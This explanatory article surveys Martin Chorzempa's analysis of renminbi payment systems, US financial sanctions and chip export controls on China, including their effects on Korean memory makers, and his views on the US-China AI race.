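Commissioner Taylor Budowich called Chorzempa "far from being an alarmist" and asked what would worry him. Chorzempa named the renminbi's share of China's trade, the volume of CIPS payments, the markets for hedging, and foreign interest in investing in China. CIPS volume had been flat for a year and a half, then jumped in March 2026. He suspected a link with the Iran war, because Iran was reportedly demanding renminbi or cryptocurrency from ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz. He said the jump would be a sign of "serious volume" if it lasted.

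CIPS payments kept growing, reaching 182.8 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the renminbi's share of China's goods trade had reached 30 percent. So at least two of Chorzempa's warning signs have moved, CIPS payments strongly and the trade share only slightly.

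SWIFT figures miss much of this. SWIFT put the renminbi at 3.26 percent of global payments in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, prefers a figure of 6 to 7 percent, which includes CIPS and transfers inside banks. Pan has an interest in the larger number, but Chorzempa had also warned that SWIFT data might understate the renminbi as more banks joined CIPS directly. Even 7 percent is less than half of China's share of world trade. *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the renminbi was gaining ground but the dollar still dominated trade and currency markets.

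CIPS, mBridge and the swap lines could also be worth a lot to Beijing even if few people use them in peacetime, so market share may be the wrong way to judge them. At the hearing, Chorzempa compared them to "an insurance policy". If the United States cut China's largest banks off from the dollar in a conflict over Taiwan, China could quickly expand these "existing pipes".

He therefore told Congress in 2021 that the United States should make payments faster and cheaper, and that it was premature for the Federal Reserve to commit to a digital dollar. In 2026 he added two concerns. Fewer banks now act as correspondents, the intermediaries that connect banks in poorer countries to the dollar system, and each extra step makes a dollar payment slower and more expensive. Allies are also building wholesale CBDC systems that may not accept private stablecoins, so he wants the United States to have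 a way to connect to them.

On both occasions he asked Congress to be careful with financial sanctions. Commissioner Jonathan Stivers objected that this argument too often becomes an excuse to spare human rights abusers. Chorzempa replied that he tends to support targeted sanctions when the evidence is good. He worried about measures with "massive spillovers", such as sanctions on China's biggest banks, but did not rule them out.

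## What has he argued about chip export controls, sanctions and AI?

Chorzempa accepts that the United States can hold back Chinese technology companies with export controls. Most of his work on the subject deals with the side effects, especially for America's allies. In 2023 and 2024 he complained that Washington did not explain its choice of targets well enough.

### The October 7 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank guide to the rules. The administration argued that China's military could use advanced chips to model hypersonic missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

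Only a handful of chips are powerful enough to fall under the US export controls on China, though people often call the rules a chip ban. In *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, Chorzempa (2023) explained that these chips were for AI and supercomputers, not ordinary consumer devices. He thought the limits on chipmaking equipment mattered more.

If the United States had restricted only the chips, China could have bought the machines and made its own chips. The rules therefore also covered equipment, software and expertise. Even a finished factory depends on all of these, because its machines can have hundreds of thousands of parts and need continuing spares and repairs from their manufacturers. American citizens and green card holders also needed permission to help make advanced chips in China, and engineers from American firms left Chinese factories at once. The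 department later clarified that they could still help with less advanced chips.

The rules count production of logic chips, which do calculations, as advanced at 14 or 16 nanometres. These numbers are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. The Taiwanese company TSMC had made 16-nanometre chips a decade earlier and was moving to 2-nanometre ones. For NAND, the memory that keeps files on a phone when the power is off, the limit is 128 layers of memory cells. Both limits were years behind the world's best factories, but Chinese companies were about to reach them in mass production. The rules therefore let most of China's existing production continue but made it much harder to move to more advanced chips.

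American export rules traditionally covered only goods made in the United States or containing enough American parts. That left a large gap, because the country makes only about 12 to 20 percent of the world's chips. After Washington restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, suppliers could still sell it chips made outside the United States. In 2020 the Commerce Department closed the gap by expanding the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

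A Taiwanese factory with American machines now had to choose between selling chips to Huawei and keeping access to those machines. Almost every advanced chipmaker faced the same choice. Three American companies had nearly 73 percent of the market for chip design software, and a US official said that American firms monopolised about 11 types of essential equipment. The October 7 controls applied the rule to the most powerful AI chips and to some blacklisted Chinese organisations.

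China could still have replaced American machines with ones from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, and they agreed in January 2023. In October 2023, the United States tightened its own rules on chipmaking and on AI chips for data centres (KIEP, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea*, 2023).

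### Korean factories in China

Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, dominate the market for memory chips. At the time of Chorzempa's brief, they had 73 percent of the market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and more than half of the market for NAND. Their only serious rival in DRAM was the American company Micron. China bought 55 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, so South Korea seemed to have a lot to lose.

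Chorzempa found that the controls did not restrict most of these sales, because they covered ordinary memory chips only if the buyer was one of a few blacklisted Chinese companies. They did endanger the Korean firms' own factories in China, which made about 40 percent of the firms' memory chips. Samsung had invested more than $25 billion in its plant in Xi'an, which produced about 15 percent of the world's NAND.

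The Commerce Department gave foreign-owned plants a one-year exemption and privately told the Korean firms that it would keep renewing it until it had a permanent solution. But the exemption did not let the plants upgrade. Logic chip factories can make money from old technology for years because simpler devices still use older chips. In memory, 90 percent of demand is for cutting-edge products, since older methods fit too little memory on a chip to compete on price. Chorzempa expected the plants in China to become uncompetitive within a few years. Their owners would then have to close or sell them, and would need China's permission to move the machines elsewhere.

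The same rules also hurt a Chinese competitor, Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC). The US government estimated that YMTC had received $24 billion in subsidies, and in 2022 the company had nearly agreed to supply Apple with NAND for iPhones. It then lost access to the equipment it needed, and in December the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Industry analysts had expected YMTC's output to grow by 60 percent in 2023, but after the controls they expected it to fall by 7 percent. Samsung raised its NAND prices by 10 percent soon after YMTC's troubles began. Chorzempa also thought the Korean economy would gain if the Korean firms invested at home instead of in China, where they risked having their technology stolen.

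YMTC has since recovered. According to The Wire China (2025), sanctions and export controls failed to contain the company, which is benefiting from the AI boom and heading for a record share sale. Chorzempa was probably right that the controls gave Korean firms some relief in 2023, but the "shutting off" of Chinese competition he described did not last.

China retaliated in 2023 by barring Micron's products from critical infrastructure. Washington then asked Seoul to make sure Korean firms did not "backfill", meaning sell Chinese customers the chips they would otherwise have bought from Micron. Chorzempa thought this would be very hard. Distributors handle many sales, and demand rises and falls sharply, so Samsung could not tell whether a new Chinese order replaced one to Micron. If the companies agreed to keep their market shares constant, they could face major antitrust cases, so he thought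 any such deal would have to be between governments.

He mainly advised the United States to replace temporary waivers with lasting rules and to explain why memory chips were a security matter. The Biden administration had not made that case directly in public. Micron had much less production in China than its Korean rivals, so allies could easily suspect that the controls were meant to help Micron.

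The exemption stayed in place, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a GMF project, credits it with sparing South Korea's economy a major shock. In October 2023 the Commerce Department gave the Korean plants open-ended permission to receive American equipment, close to what Chorzempa had asked for. But in August 2025 it said it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, and then gave Samsung and SK hynix licences for 2026 only. These changes support his warning about uncertainty. He had also guessed that demand for the plants' existing products could last at least three years, and the firms still wanted equipment for the plants in 2026.

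### Did Korean exports suffer?

A later study in South Korea's *KDI Journal of Economic Policy* seems to contradict Chorzempa's finding that the controls largely spared Korean sales. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho found that chip exports fell by 14 percent after October 2022. Memory exports fell by 32 percent, exports of discrete devices (simple components such as single transistors and diodes) by 26 percent, and exports of parts for those devices by 43 percent. Kim and Cho used a gravity equation, a standard model that predicts trade between countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether exports to China and Hong Kong were unusually low after the controls began.

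Both findings can be true, because Chorzempa examined what the rules allowed Korean firms to sell, while Kim and Cho measured what South Korea actually exported. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip has no use for the memory that goes with it, and a cautious exporter may stop shipments that are still legal. Chorzempa's brief probably understated this indirect damage.

The controls probably did not cause the whole fall, though. They began when the memory industry had large unsold stocks, and a statistical marker for "China after October 2022" also picks up anything else that changed for Chinese buyers at the time. Weak Chinese demand for electronics would more easily explain the drop in transistors and diodes, since most of these parts are far from the advanced technology the rules targeted. Kim and Cho found no significant relationship after the United States tightened the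 rules in October 2023.

The two works also differ on prices. Chorzempa cited Samsung's 10 percent price increase as a sign that the controls had helped Korean firms, while Kim and Cho found lower average prices for exported memory chips. Prices might have fallen further if YMTC had been free to expand, but Kim and Cho did not test that. Korean export figures leave out the chips that Samsung and SK hynix make and sell inside China, so the study has little bearing on the danger to their factories, which was Chorzempa's main concern.

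### Counting American sanctions

*The rise of US economic sanctions on China*, which Chorzempa and two PIIE colleagues published in December 2024, introduced a dataset of Chinese companies and other organisations on US export control and sanctions lists (Chorzempa, Lovely and Wan, 2024). The Entity List limits what an organisation can buy, while the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals freezes its targets' property and cuts them off from the American financial system. Combining the lists lets readers see how heavily each administration used these tools.

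The first Trump administration added three times as many Chinese entities as the previous four administrations, and the Biden administration added even more. Most targets were in high technology, especially electronics, defence, aviation and space.

These counts are good evidence that both parties in Washington have come to rely on blacklists, but they are a poor measure of the pressure on China, because a company as large as Huawei can count the same as a small trading company. One target can also account for many entries. In August 2020 the Commerce Department added 38 foreign affiliates of Huawei at once, according to Kim and Cho. The counts also don't show whether a listed company lost access to American technology or whether Beijing changed its behaviour. Chorzempa and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are so complex that their effectiveness is difficult to assess.

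They warn that isolating Chinese firms may hold back innovation at American and allied companies, encourage evasion and speed up innovation in China. They also object that officials choose the targets in secret, which makes those officials hard to hold accountable.

### What a listing does to a Chinese company

More direct evidence on effectiveness came in January 2026 from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government. The Commerce Department had added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2013, and the researchers examined what happened to their finances. They compared firms before and after they were added, using firms not on the list to estimate what would have happened anyway. The data covered 2012 to 2024 and included both private and publicly traded companies.

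On average, a listing reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent, its assets by 36 percent and its workforce by 33 percent. Most of these effects lasted. Listing had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, which measures whether a company can meet its debts. The companies generally became much smaller but stayed in business.

These losses are large, though China as a whole probably lost less. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically observe whether listed companies set up new companies to get around the restrictions. If they did, some of the missing revenue would have moved to the new companies. Unlisted Chinese competitors may also have taken over some of the customers.

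Earlier research that they review supports some of the warnings in the PIIE brief. In one study, Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses increased their research spending by roughly 50 percent. Several others found that companies did more research or filed more patents after the department put them on the Entity List. Another found that American suppliers of blacklisted companies stopped exporting to China, and that their profits and employment suffered. The Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and in other countries. A listing can therefore seriously harm a company while making China less dependent on American technology in the long run.

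### Nvidia, Huawei and the AI races

The argument over dependence became more urgent in 2025. Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, had designed its H20 chip to stay within the Biden administration's limits. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that showed Chinese AI was more advanced than many people had suspected. The Commerce Department responded by restricting the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*. President Trump later allowed sales again, but by September the Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

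Chorzempa took part in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an online discussion published on 30 September 2025. The closing comment is probably his, since it is about AI chips. Its author described a "pincer movement" of export bans from Washington and import bans from Beijing, and suggested two reasons for the Chinese ban. Beijing might be accepting weaker AI in the short term to build an industry without American chips, or it might be bargaining for better American chips.

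The author took a firmer position on high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM that feeds data to an AI chip very quickly and that Huawei needs to make its own AI chips. The Trump administration wanted to keep China "addicted" to American technology, and the author argued that looser controls on this memory would defeat that purpose by helping Huawei replace Nvidia in China. If the comment is Chorzempa's, he had by then found a more specific reason to control some memory chips than any the Biden administration had given publicly by 2023.

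The United States did offer better chips. On 13 January 2026 it formally opened the way for exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Six weeks later a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The lack of sales does not show which explanation of Beijing's ban was right, because each sale also needed an American licence. In November 2026, however, Washington restricted China's access to overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026). These centres had let Chinese companies use advanced chips without importing them.

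Experts disagree about whether selling chips to China would slow its drive for self-reliance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some want to remove controls partly to increase Chinese reliance on American firms, while others fear that this would fill gaps in China's supply. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the Biden administration's AI chip policy largely a failure. ITIF supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but thinks that shutting American companies out of the whole Chinese market does more harm than good. The ChinaFile comment argues that Beijing was unlikely to trust any deal enough to give up its pursuit of self-reliance. If that is right, selling more chips would earn American companies money without creating much lasting dependence.

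Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner recommends combining targeted restrictions with domestic investment in innovation. This view is compatible with Chorzempa's 2023 brief, in which he wrote that the United States could apply effective controls on chips "at least for now".

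In October 2026 Chorzempa discussed AI at greater length on a podcast with the China scholar Elizabeth Economy. According to the Hoover Institution's episode summary, *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he distinguished three races: to build the most capable models, to spread the use of AI at home, and to spread it abroad. He also weighed the trade-offs of chip controls, which can help the United States in one race and hurt it in another. A shortage of Nvidia chips makes it harder for Chinese labs to train the best models but also gives Huawei more customers.

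Chorzempa and Economy discussed why China may be less far ahead in using AI than many people assume. He cited an analysis by Jeffrey Ding, who called China's adoption of DeepSeek "shallow, narrow, and slow". They also discussed what a new dialogue on AI between the two governments could achieve. Hoover's summary does not mention AI safety or alignment.

Chorzempa drew on his knowledge of fintech to explain how Beijing regulates AI. Officials have introduced registration and censorship requirements, and they supervise the labs behind the scenes. He thinks the boom and crackdown in fintech helped shape this approach. When the Hoover Institution released the episode, he had a paper on AI and China forthcoming for one of its projects.
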